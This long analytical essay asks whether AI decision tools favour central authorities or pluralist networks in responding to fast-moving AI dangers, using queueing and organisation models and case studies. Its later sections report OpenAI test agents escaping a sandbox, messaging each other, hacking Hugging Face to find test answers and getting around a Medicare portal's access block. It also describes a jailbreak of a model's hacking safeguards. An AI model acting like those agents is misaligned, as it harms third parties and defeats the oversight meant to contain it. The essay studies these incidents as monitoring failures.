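# Whether AI decision tools speed up central authorities more than pluralist networks

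## What is being compared, and why fast takeoff makes it matter

AI decision tools are software systems that watch for problems, analyse evidence and draft decisions. Governments, companies, courts, newspapers and university laboratories can all use them. Historians, economists and AI-policy researchers disagree about who gains most from them. Some expect the tools to remove the delays that have long hampered rulers who try to decide everything from one place. Others expect them to let many separate bodies spot trouble and respond together much sooner than they can now. The disagreement matters because some researchers think AI itself may soon produce dangers that develop within weeks, and one proposed remedy is to put advanced AI under a single authority.

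Suppose a new AI model turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks. People have to discover this and stop others from using the model that way. The question is whether one authority with the power to order a halt would end the harm sooner than many independent actors, each free to object, repair, sue or publish, if both had AI tools.

Something close to this happened in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic, a US AI developer, released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos models with added safeguards against hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around the model's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak", and that Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials and then to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On June 12 the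 Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for everyone (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls*, 2026).

Both sides can cite this case, because an independent company noticed the problem and a national government, acting alone, had the models taken offline a day after hearing of it.

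### Central authority and pluralist network

A central authority is a body with a single chain of command that can decide for everyone concerned. Three different bodies fit that description, and they lose time in different places.

An autocratic government needs few approvals to act, and its delays come mostly from handling information. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of the historian's book on information networks, describes a totalitarian system as one in which all information flows to the centre, which cannot cope with the volume and makes serious mistakes, with no mechanism to correct them.

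A democratic executive, such as a president and cabinet, cannot command the legislature, courts or press. It can move quickly where the law already gives it the power to act, as with the export controls of June 2026. Elsewhere it has to consult and persuade. In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. Trump said the force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Outreach on that scale may well improve decisions, but it takes longer than issuing an order.

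The remaining kind is a single national AI project, in which the state builds the most advanced systems itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas). Such a project could halt a model without persuading any company, since it would own the model. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) expects it to be more bureaucratic than several competing projects, and to leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Trouble inside the project would therefore probably take longer to notice. Approval might come sooner, though, because a lone project would get a larger share of the government's attention than any one of several would. As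 Forethought points out, "there's only one President".

A pluralist network consists of many independent actors who can each notice, object and act, and none of whom can command the rest. Its members are usually firms, courts, researchers, journalists and rival agencies. A democratic country contains both forms. Its executive is a central authority on matters that the law lets it decide for everyone, and one actor among many on the rest. What slows a network depends on its quorum, the number of independent actors who must agree or act before the response takes effect. The quorum is one when a firm repairs its own product, while a pact among developers to withhold a dangerous kind of model may need nearly all of them.

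### Four things that "fast" can mean

Response time here means the time from the start of a problem to effective action against it. It consists of the time to notice, decide and act. Correcting a mistake takes additional time, which writers often leave out when they call one system "faster" than another.

The Fable 5 case gives rough values for all four. Noticing took two days at most, from the release on June 9 to Jassy's call on June 11. Deciding took about one more. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company announced the shutdown the same day. Fable 5 came back nineteen days later, on July 1. During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with the Commerce Department and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on a classifier, a second AI system that recognizes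 prompts linked to the jailbreak and diverts them to an older model. Anthropic claims that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of test cases. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) described the reopening as the result of a government review, although Mythos 5 stayed available only to a limited set of vetted US organizations.

Accounts differ on whether the nineteen days corrected a mistaken release or a mistaken order. If the flaw was serious, the release was the mistake, and the order protected the public while Anthropic fixed it. Anthropic says the method found only a few minor vulnerabilities that people already knew about, and that other developers' models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. If so, the order was the mistake. But Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* reports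 that an unnamed White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and saw sufficient evidence of a serious vulnerability.

The disagreement affects how to measure the government's response time. If Anthropic is right about the rival models, anyone could still get the capability by using them, so the government's quick order was never effective action against it and does not show a short response time.

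The government also didn't fully control how quickly it acted. Nolan, citing two people familiar with Amazon, reports that Jassy raised the flaw on a call already arranged to discuss something else. Politico reports instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If Nolan's account is correct, luck did much to shorten the time between the discovery and the order.

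Speed is also separate from the quality of the decision, though errors eventually take time to correct. Suppose a central authority decides in an hour but needs a year to reverse a bad decision, while a network needs a week to decide and another week to reverse a bad decision. The authority is much faster when the decision turns out right, but when it turns out wrong, the network has reversed it after two weeks and the authority only after a year.

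### Fast takeoff and the centralization case

In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within weeks or months. The idea depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems that do AI research build better AI systems, which then do the research better still. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research and development will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He called his view reluctant.

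Automated research need not mean a fast takeoff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects it to compress decades of scientific progress "into years or months", and the longer end of that range is much slower than a fast takeoff. It also warns that by default there will be no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a slow takeoff, in which economic output might grow by 10 to 30% a year before accelerating further. According to the textbook, the main advantage of a slow takeoff is that it leaves time to adjust safety measures and for different actors and institutions to coordinate.

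The time available would depend on how long one trip round the loop takes, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, and that such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. He also identifies a class of growth that is faster than any exponential but does not approach infinity at any finite date.

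A made-up example shows why this matters for response times. Suppose the first round takes 90 days. If every later round also takes 90 days, about four fit into a year, and a nineteen-day delay like the one over Fable 5 uses up a fifth of a round. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, the total is 90 + 45 + 22.5 + ..., which never exceeds 180 days, so any number of rounds fits into half a year. A nineteen-day delay that begins with the fourth round, which takes about eleven days, then lasts through that round, the whole of the next and most of the one after, so a response that would be prompt at the constant pace comes too late.

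This worry leads to the centralization case, the argument that advanced AI should be placed under one authority. Its proponents argue that in a fast takeoff, a dangerous capability could spread before many independent actors agreed on what to do, so only a body able to decide for all of them could act soon enough. Because such a body takes time to build, they say, it has to exist before the takeoff starts.

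Critics object mainly to the concentration of power, and Forethought tentatively guesses that centralizing would do net harm for that reason. *AI centralization and the One Ring* also argues that citizens probably couldn't give proper consent to an AGI project run by a coalition of nations early in a fast takeoff, though AI might help with that process later. The need for consent would therefore slow the central side too, at least if its authority is to be legitimate.

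### What AI tools might change

The case for centralization depends on comparing how quickly central authorities and pluralist networks respond, and AI tools may change the speed of both. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018), the best-known statement that these tools favour the centre, argues that dictatorships fell behind in the twentieth century because nobody could process all the available information in one place quickly enough to decide well, whereas AI can. Machine learning also improves with more data, so a state that pools records on a billion people will get better algorithms than one that respects privacy and holds partial records on a million. On this view, concentrating information, once a handicap for authoritarian governments, may become their decisive advantage.

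The argument is mostly about analysis and barely addresses who approves decisions or whether anyone obeys them. Harari also treated the outcome as open. His essay's closing passage, reprinted in Democracy Digest's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, urges readers to keep distributed data processing more efficient than centralized data processing. His later book is even more hesitant. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future* summarizes its view that AI has mixed effects on totalitarian regimes, which gain total surveillance but must then keep the surveillance system aligned with their wishes. Democracies, meanwhile, may lose their ability to correct themselves as computers take over decisions that voters do not understand.

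*Spirals of Delusion*, by Farrell, Newman and Wallace, goes further and disputes that autocrats gain at all. It argues that AI can undermine such regimes "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies", a line quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*. This objection concerns the quality of decisions. A deluded government with AI tools could still decide very quickly, but it would lose time later discovering and undoing its errors.

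The argument that AI favours networks has no equally famous statement and has to draw on work about related subjects. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that breakthroughs come from many people exploring separately, and contrasts Silicon Valley with Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's centrally controlled technology city. In his account, planners manage standardized operations well but do badly when technology is uncertain. His subject is innovation, but a new kind of danger is also unfamiliar, and many separate searchers should have a better chance of finding it. The Fable 5 case partly supports this. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, yet Amazon's team found a way through within two days of release. It seems fair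 to credit the addition of another independent team, but it is unclear how much AI tools contributed.

AI may also speed up both sides without changing which is faster, but that ranking matters less than whether each side is fast enough to prevent irreversible harm. Suppose a central authority needs 10 days to respond and a network needs 30, and AI cuts these times to 5 and 15. If the harm becomes irreversible after 20 days, the network used to be too late but can now respond in time, so the case for centralizing loses its main premise for this danger. If the limit is 12 days, only the authority can respond in time, with or without AI.

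Equal gains also require equal adoption. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, warns that a country that automates its military and executive branch without upgrading its checks and balances will give its leaders so much power that its people may never be free again.

### An older dispute

Economists debated a version of this question in the 1930s and 1940s. Defenders of socialism such as Oskar Lange argued that a planning board could set workable prices for a whole economy. Friedrich von Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could gather the dispersed knowledge this would require. He too was concerned with speed, and described society's economic problem as mainly one of "rapid adaptation to changes".

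In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu asked whether AI reopens the question. He saw two challenges to Hayek. One is that AI could do the planner's calculations. Acemoglu called this "a very big if" and thought it would settle little even if true, because better information processing does not improve a ruler's aims. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and used it to extract as much grain as possible while five million people starved. Hayek was also concerned with how new information is created as well as how existing information is used, and some information can never enter statistics.

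Acemoglu thought the other challenge went deeper. Markets may themselves stop being decentralized if a few companies build the models and a large share of humanity gets its information from the same one. In 2023 he had Google and Microsoft in mind. That description is dated, since Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 come from three other developers, but the worry still applies because a network whose members all consult one model may in practice have only one watcher. Acemoglu concluded that decentralization is still desirable but that preserving it in the age of AI may take regulation, whereas Hayek is usually cited to argue against regulation.

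When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and every user economizes without having to consult the others. The parallel with planning is limited because no price change signals a dangerous AI capability, so the members of a network have to warn one another and agree on a response.

### The steps of a response

A response to a danger, on either side, passes through five steps.

1. Noticing: someone detects that something is wrong, as Amazon's researchers did.
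2. Reporting: the warning reaches people who can do something about it. Amazon's went to Anthropic and then, through Jassy, to Bessent.
3. Analysis and drafting: people work out what the problem is and prepare a response. In June 2026 this meant a review with the National Security Agency, a meeting of senior officials and three calls with Anthropic's chief executive.
4. Approval: someone with the power to do so makes a decision binding. Here that was the Commerce Department's order.
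5. Joint action: everyone whose part the response requires carries it out.

Reporting, analysis and approval together make up the time to decide. Under a central authority, one approval covers everyone, and joint action depends largely on obedience. In a network, each member approves for itself, so approval and joint action merge and end only when enough members have acted to make a quorum. Correcting a mistake means repeating all five steps, starting with someone noticing that the response was wrong.

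## How much a faster step shortens the whole response

When the steps of a response follow one another, the response time is the sum of the times they take. A tool that speeds up one step can therefore save no more than that step used to take. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest goes on at its old pace, then

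speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, give two examples of the limit. However powerful the tool, speeding up 95% of a task makes the whole at most 20 times as fast, and speeding up half makes it at most twice as fast. The law they use describes work shared among several processors, and they found that it also limits teams of AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps). The law applies equally to a government department.

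### Thirty days under a central authority

The numbers in this and later examples are invented. A central authority takes 10 days to notice a problem, 6 to get reports to the centre, 5 to analyse them, 4 to draft a response and 5 to approve it, for a total of 30 days. Everyone then obeys at once, so joint action takes no time.

If AI makes analysis and drafting ten times faster, those 9 days shrink to 0.9 and the response takes 21.9 days. In Amdahl's law, p is 0.3 and s is 10, so the whole response is only 1.37 times faster. Even if analysis and drafting were instant, the response would still take 21 days.

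If AI speeds up everything except approval tenfold, the other steps take 2.5 days instead of 25, and the total falls from 30 days to 7.5. Approval now takes two-thirds of the time, and its share grows as the other steps get faster. Halving the approval time would now shorten the response by a third, compared with a twelfth before. If approval also became ten times faster, the authority would respond in 3 days.

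### Many watchers and a quorum

A pluralist network instead gains time because its members work in parallel. For example, 20 independent watchers might each need 60 days on average to notice a problem alone. If a watcher's chance of noticing it on any given day stays the same however long the problem has lasted (an exponential waiting time), the 20 together notice at 20 times the rate of one, and the first does so after 60/20 = 3 days on average.

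Now suppose that the response takes effect once 6 of 10 actors have acted, and that each needs 10 days on average, again with exponential times. With ten actors at work, one finishes after 10/10 = 1 day on average. Nine remain, and the next finishes 10/9 days later, then 10/8, and so on until the sixth. The sum is about 8.5 days. In general, a quorum of k among n actors who each take m days on average needs

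wait = m × (Hn − Hn−k), where Hn = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n

If six of the ten members must act, the wait is 10 × (H10 − H4), or 8.5 days. With the 3 days of noticing, the network responds in 11.5 days, much faster than the authority's 30. If all ten must act, the wait is 10 × H10, or 29.3 days, and the total is 32.3 days, slightly longer than the authority's. Ten of those days are spent waiting for the slowest member after the other nine have acted, when nobody else can finish in its place.

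AI might raise the number of watchers to 100 and cut each actor's time to 2 days, in which case the earliest warning would come after 0.6 days.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Response time in days |
|---|---|
| Central authority, no AI | 30 |
| Central authority, analysis and drafting 10 times faster | 21.9 |
| Central authority, everything but approval 10 times faster | 7.5 |
| Central authority, every step 10 times faster | 3 |
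| Network, no AI, 6 of 10 must act | 11.5 |
| Network, no AI, all 10 must act | 32.3 |
| Network with AI, 6 of 10 must act | 2.3 |
| Network with AI, all 10 must act | 6.5 |

While approval still takes the authority 5 days, the network with AI responds faster even if all ten members must act. Once approval is fast as well, the authority takes 3 days. The network is then faster if seven of the ten members must act (2.8 days) but slower if eight must (3.5 days).

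Assuming that each actor takes 2 days may make the network look faster than it is, since firms, courts and agencies have approvals of their own. If an actor spends 5 of its 10 days on its own approval and AI makes only the rest ten times faster, the actor takes 5.5 days. The network then needs 5.3 days with a quorum of six and 16.7 with a quorum of ten. An authority that needs 7.5 days is slower than the network with a quorum of six, but takes less than half as long as the network with a quorum of ten.

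An authority can also use what the network's watchers notice, as the US government did in June 2026 when it acted on a flaw that Amazon had found. In the example, listening to the 20 outside watchers would cut noticing from 10 days to 3 and the total from 30 to 23. With 100 watchers, and with AI speeding up everything but approval, the total would be 7.1 days instead of 7.5, a small gain because noticing would no longer be the main delay.

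### Queues

The 5 days of approval in the example may consist mostly of waiting. If cases reach an office at random, and it deals with them one at a time with some taking longer than others, the standard formula for the average time from arrival to decision is

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both measured in cases per day. An office that can handle 10 cases a day and receives 8 takes half a day over each. If arrivals rise to 9.8, it takes 5 days. Less than a quarter more work has made everyone wait ten times as long, and at 10 arrivals a day or more the backlog grows without end.

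This can turn a gain at one step into a loss for the whole response. Suppose the authority's approval step is such an office, already receiving 9.8 cases a day. AI makes analysis and drafting ten times faster, and because drafts now take less work, departments submit slightly more of them. At 9.9 cases a day, approval takes 10 days and the whole response lengthens from 21.9 days to 26.9. At 9.95, approval takes 20 days and the whole response takes 36.9, longer than before anyone used AI.

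Under the same formula, a small speedup can also help the authority. If a tool lets the office clear 11 cases a day instead of 10, while arrivals stay at 9.8, the average approval time falls from 5 days to about 20 hours. An authority can also take urgent cases first, which the formula ignores, if somebody recognizes that they are urgent.

Splitting the work among separate offices makes queues worse. If ten offices each receive 0.8 cases a day and can each clear one, a case takes 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 days, against half a day if a single office handles all the cases at ten times the speed. Part of that advantage comes from assuming that one office can work on a case ten times as fast. Ten clerks who can each clear one case a day but draw from a common pile would take about 1.2 days per case, still much less than 5. A network whose members cannot pass work to one another loses this benefit.

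Networks that do pass work along can also become congested. *Optimal Information Transmission in Organizations* (Arenas, Cabrales and colleagues, 2003) models a fixed communication network in which problems arise at random points and must be routed to the right specialist using only local information. The paper identifies a threshold at which such a network collapses from congestion and calculates the average delay below it.

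### Acting on old information

Economists have studied why large organizations are slow even when everyone in them works hard. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as processors that work at a limited speed but can handle any amount of information given enough time. A decision-maker's processing capacity, the amount of incoming information it can take into account in one round of decisions, so depends on how long the round lasts. Radner judged an organization by how many managers it needs and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

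Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, restate an earlier result on the fastest way for P managers to compare N items and pick one. Each manager works through N/P items, and then they merge their results in pairs, halving the number of results in every round. This takes N/P + log2 P units of time. If everyone else instead reports directly to one chief, who goes through all the results alone, it takes N/(P − 1) + P − 1. With 240 items, a single manager needs 240 units, 16 managers who merge in pairs need 19, and 15 subordinates with one chief need 31.

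Amdahl's law also applies to this calculation. If AI reads the raw items ten times as fast but people still merge the results, the pairwise arrangement drops from 19 units to 5.5, while the arrangement with one chief drops only from 31 to 16.6, because the chief still has to go through 15 results. An authority that buys AI for its staff while its leader insists on seeing everything would gain little.

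*The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) starts from the time people need to absorb information from others. In its analysis, efficient networks involve some centralization, and people delegate only when they are overloaded. AI that relieves overload at the top would remove that reason to delegate, which supports the view that AI decision tools favour central authorities.

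Delay also makes the centre's information old. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, describes a head office that needs 4 + log2 n periods to divide a resource among n shops. For 1,024 shops that is 14 periods. If the head office divides the resource among 32 divisions of 32 shops, each division needs 9 periods to share out its part, so it acts on information that is 5 periods fresher. But the head office's information is then 18 periods old, because it passes through the divisions first. Collecting more data does not solve this. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, found that a larger sample gives a firm a more precise picture of the world, but the world has changed more by the time the firm uses it.

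Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, a draft marked as preliminary, concludes that faster managers make larger and more centralized organizations optimal, and that a faster-changing environment does the opposite. In his equations, the two effects cancel exactly if managers work twice as fast, the environment changes twice as fast and an hour of a manager's time costs twice as much. The best structure then stays the same. So if AI speeds up dangers as much as it speeds up the people handling them, the centre gains no new advantage in this theory.

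Evidence from earlier information technology is inconclusive. Van Zandt and Radner's *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (1999) cites a 1994 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked the technology to smaller firms, although faster managers alone should have made firms larger. Van Zandt and Radner suggest that the technology also sped up every firm's competitors, which would make delay at headquarters more harmful.

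In *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026) work out when fresh local information beats a complete but older overview. Their first example is estimating the current average of two unrelated quantities, each measured by its own sensor. One up-to-date reading removes half of the uncertainty about the average. Two readings of age τ, one from each sensor, remove a fraction e^(−2τ/T) of it, where T, the coherence time, measures how slowly the quantities change. This fraction falls to one half when τ is about 0.35 T, and beyond that age the single fresh reading gives the better estimate.

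In the 30-day example, the authority's information is 20 days old when it acts, because reporting, analysis, drafting and approval all come after noticing. If the danger has a coherence time of 20 days, the authority does better than local actors only when its information is less than about 7 days old, so here local actors do better. If AI speeds up everything but approval, the information is 6.5 days old, just inside the limit, and the authority does better because of its overview. But if AI also makes the danger change twice as fast, the limit drops to 3.5 days, and the authority does better only if it speeds up approval too, which cuts the age to 2 days.

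A greater need for coordination raises the limit. Moeller and Krishnamachari also analyse a large group whose members draw on a shared resource. For this group, the limit is again about 0.35 T if the penalty for poor coordination weighs as much as the members' own costs, but about 1.2 T if it weighs ten times as much. With a coherence time of 20 days, 1.2 T is 24 days, so even the authority without AI would beat actors who each look only at their own surroundings.

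The comparison assumes that all members want the same thing and that each relies on readings that are all the same age. A member that has both its own fresh reading and the older overview can do at least as well as with either alone, so a network that gets regular bulletins from a central office may do better than either a purely central arrangement or a network without bulletins.

### Errors, motives and links between steps

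Adding up the days each step takes gives the total response time only if the first response succeeds. If a share e of responses fail and each failure restarts the whole process, the average time to a successful response is the length of one round divided by 1 − e. An authority that takes 30 days per round and fails one time in ten needs 33.3 days on average. If AI cuts the round to 21.9 days but raises the failure rate to 35%, the average is 33.7 days, slightly longer than before.

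False alarms also reduce the value of extra watchers. If each watcher has a 5% chance of mistaking something harmless for a danger, and they err independently, at least one of 20 will raise a false alarm 64% of the time, and at least one of 100 almost always will. A quorum protects against this. If six of ten independent actors must agree, and each has the same 5% error rate, the chance of a mistaken response is about three in a million. Much of the delay a quorum causes therefore serves to prevent mistaken responses.

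Schulte and Grüner cite a related result by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, who compared a hierarchy, in which every level must approve a project, with a "polyarchy", in which one decision-maker can approve a project that another has turned down. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. Speed and accuracy don't always conflict, though, because in Schulte and Grüner's own model, where managers sometimes pick the worse of two options, the fastest of the three arrangements they compare also makes the best choices.

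The arithmetic also assumes that everyone wants the response to succeed. Van Zandt and Radner explicitly set incentives aside. In the quorum example, if four of the ten actors never act because they would lose too much from the response, the other six must all act, and the wait rises from 8.5 days to 24.5. With a quorum of seven, the wait would never end. Under a central authority, the same reluctance can lead officials to hold back embarrassing reports, and faster analysis at the centre cannot make up for missing reports.

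The steps affect one another. An authority that drafts its response while it is still analyzing the problem can save up to 4 of its 30 days without any AI. But faster noticing can slow down approval, because a hundred watchers send more warnings than twenty, many of them false, and the approving office can still decide only ten cases a day.

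## Noticing a problem: one monitoring system or many watchers

A response cannot begin until somebody notices the problem, and AI monitoring divides that step into four stages. In a health ministry that can see every hospital's records, the software first collects signals, such as each hospital's weekly count of pneumonia patients. It then flags anomalies by comparing each count with the usual one. If a hospital normally admits 12 such patients a week and the numbers vary at random, it will admit 20 or more in about 2% of ordinary weeks, so a count of 20 is unusual enough to flag. Next, the software ranks the flagged cases. Older systems use fixed rules, while newer ones use a language model to read each case, look for similar ones and judge how serious they are together. Finally, the system sends the top cases to a person by email, on a screen or with a phone call at night.

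Outsiders go through the same stages with poorer data. A newspaper, a university laboratory or a foreign agency has no hospital records, so its software collects news reports, social media posts and published statistics, and can't flag a problem until someone has made signs of it public. But outsiders choose what to look for, and no superior can tell them to drop it.

### Wuhan, December 2019

People often cite the start of the Covid-19 pandemic as a case of outsiders noticing a problem before an official system did. It predates today's language models, so it is mostly evidence about people and early news-scanning software.

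China had built an official channel for this kind of danger after the SARS epidemic of 2003, when local officials hid cases. From 2004, hospital doctors could report a dangerous infection on an online form that went straight to the national disease-control centre in Beijing, bypassing the city and the province. In Wuhan the alarms came in this order:

- **December 26–27.** Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist, saw several patients with the same unusual pneumonia, three of them from one family. Her hospital told the district disease-control office on the 27th.
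- **December 30.** Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent internal notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. By that evening people were sharing copies online, along with a laboratory report that pointed to a SARS-like virus.
- **December 31, around noon in Wuhan.** HealthMap, an automated service at Boston Children's Hospital that scans news and posts, issued an alert at 11:12 p.m. Boston time on the 30th. ProMED, a mailing list on which disease specialists check and circulate reports, followed at 11:59.
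- **December 31, early afternoon in Wuhan.** The health commission announced 27 cases. BlueDot, a Toronto company whose software scans reports in many languages, warned its clients the same day.

The outside services were therefore only about an hour ahead of the city's own announcement, and about four days behind the first hospital report. Software did not clearly beat people either. The Associated Press reported in February 2020 that HealthMap's system rated its alert only three out of five for seriousness, and that its staff took days to recognize the alert's importance. Marjorie Pollack, the epidemiologist who wrote ProMED's alert, had started work on it about four hours before HealthMap's went out, because a contact had emailed her about the posts.

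The official channel failed earlier, at the local level. According to a New York Times investigation of March 2020, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who disliked sending bad news upward and kept cases out of the national system. Officials in Beijing learned of the outbreak from the leaked notices. Better software in Beijing would have made little difference, because it would have had almost no reports to analyse. Software that read hospital records directly might have raised the alarm sooner, though a few dozen pneumonia cases in winter are hard to tell from flu.

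### Hugging Face, July 2026

By July 2026 both insiders and outsiders had much stronger tools. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack by running them as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test answers.

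In noticing the problem, OpenAI resembled a central authority because it had complete records that nobody else could see, though it can't decide for anyone else. Hugging Face saw only its own systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, in which the Italian firm noze summarizes a later, more detailed Hugging Face report.

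| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop | |
| July 5 | After an outage and another alert, staff find that agents had taken control of an internal server, and shut it down | |
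| July 7 | The tests resume | |
| July 11–13 | The tests continue | Agents break into the company's systems until staff cut their network access |
| July 16 | | The company announces the break-in. It does not know who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are safe | |
| July 19 | A new alert leads staff to start stopping the tests five and a half hours later | |
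| July 20 | Staff find Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and report them | The company confirms that they match ones its attacker had taken |

Hugging Face, the victim, could see only a small part of the activity, but it noticed the attack and ended it within days. OpenAI had been getting warnings since May and identified its own agents a week after the attack was over. Tracing the attack to them required both companies' records. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had stolen but not who was behind it. OpenAI held the stolen keys but did not know that its agents had used them in the break-in, which it had read about four days earlier.

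OpenAI's monitoring collected and flagged the signals, but the failure came afterwards, when people had to judge how much each alert mattered and tell those who could act on it. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

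Something similar happened at Hugging Face. In its disclosure, the company credits a language model that sorts security signals and says that linking those signals exposed the break-in. But according to noze's summary of the later report, several tools gave signals during the attack and nobody raised their priority, so the signals were not connected while the attack was running. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* concludes that the software that links related signals detected the attack but failed to get the attention of the people on duty, which would reconcile the two accounts. The intruder did much of its work over a weekend, with 44% of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered falling on Saturday, July 11.

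AI clearly helped with the investigation that followed. Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and says the agents did in hours what would usually take days. The evidence that AI helped anyone notice the attack sooner is weaker, because Hugging Face is judging its own tools and nobody has measured how long ordinary software would have taken with the same signals.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim for a system it has since expanded, which examines agents' written reasoning and actions as they work. The company says that if the system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI knew what to look for when it made the estimate, and it does not say how many false alarms the system raises. An earlier alert also would not have been enough unless staff had responded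 to it differently than they did to the June 27 alert, which they looked into before letting the test continue.

Few outsiders can check any of this. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period excludes the warnings of May, June and July 5 and the response of July 19 and 20, so the explanation of why OpenAI noticed so late rests mainly on OpenAI's own account.

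### The Medicare portal

On June 18, three weeks before those events, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was researching medical spending, and when the portal blocked its access to some information, it found a way around the block. It reached non-public files, but OpenAI and the Australian government say they have found no sign that it saw patients' records.

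Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised an investigation that would also examine why the government's systems had missed it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains that OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing misbehaviour by its models, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face's watchers therefore contributed indirectly to the discovery of a breach they could not have seen themselves.

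TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to August 11, 54 days after the event. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an account based on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. No staff could read that many, so software must have done most of the searching. This is probably the best example in either incident of AI finding something people had missed, but the discovery came from old records, long after anyone could have stopped the event.

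OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. It said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. On September 10 it emailed an inbox for public tips about security flaws at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. According to Information Age's timeline, staff found the message about 35 hours later, in a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

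News of the break-in took about 93 days to reach the prime minister's office, and 54 of those days passed before anyone noticed it. Live monitoring that caught the agent at once would have saved more than half the time, but the other 39 days were spent checking facts, waiting for reports to be read and passing them from one office to the next.

### A hundred watchers with five models

In the earlier example, 100 watchers who would each need 60 days alone give their first warning after 0.6 days, but only if they are independent. Suppose instead that they all read the same public sources, that each relies on one of five AI models, and that everyone using the same model notices a problem at the same moment. The 100 watchers are then equivalent to five independent ones, and the first warning comes after 60/5 = 12 days, later than the 10 days the central authority needed without AI.

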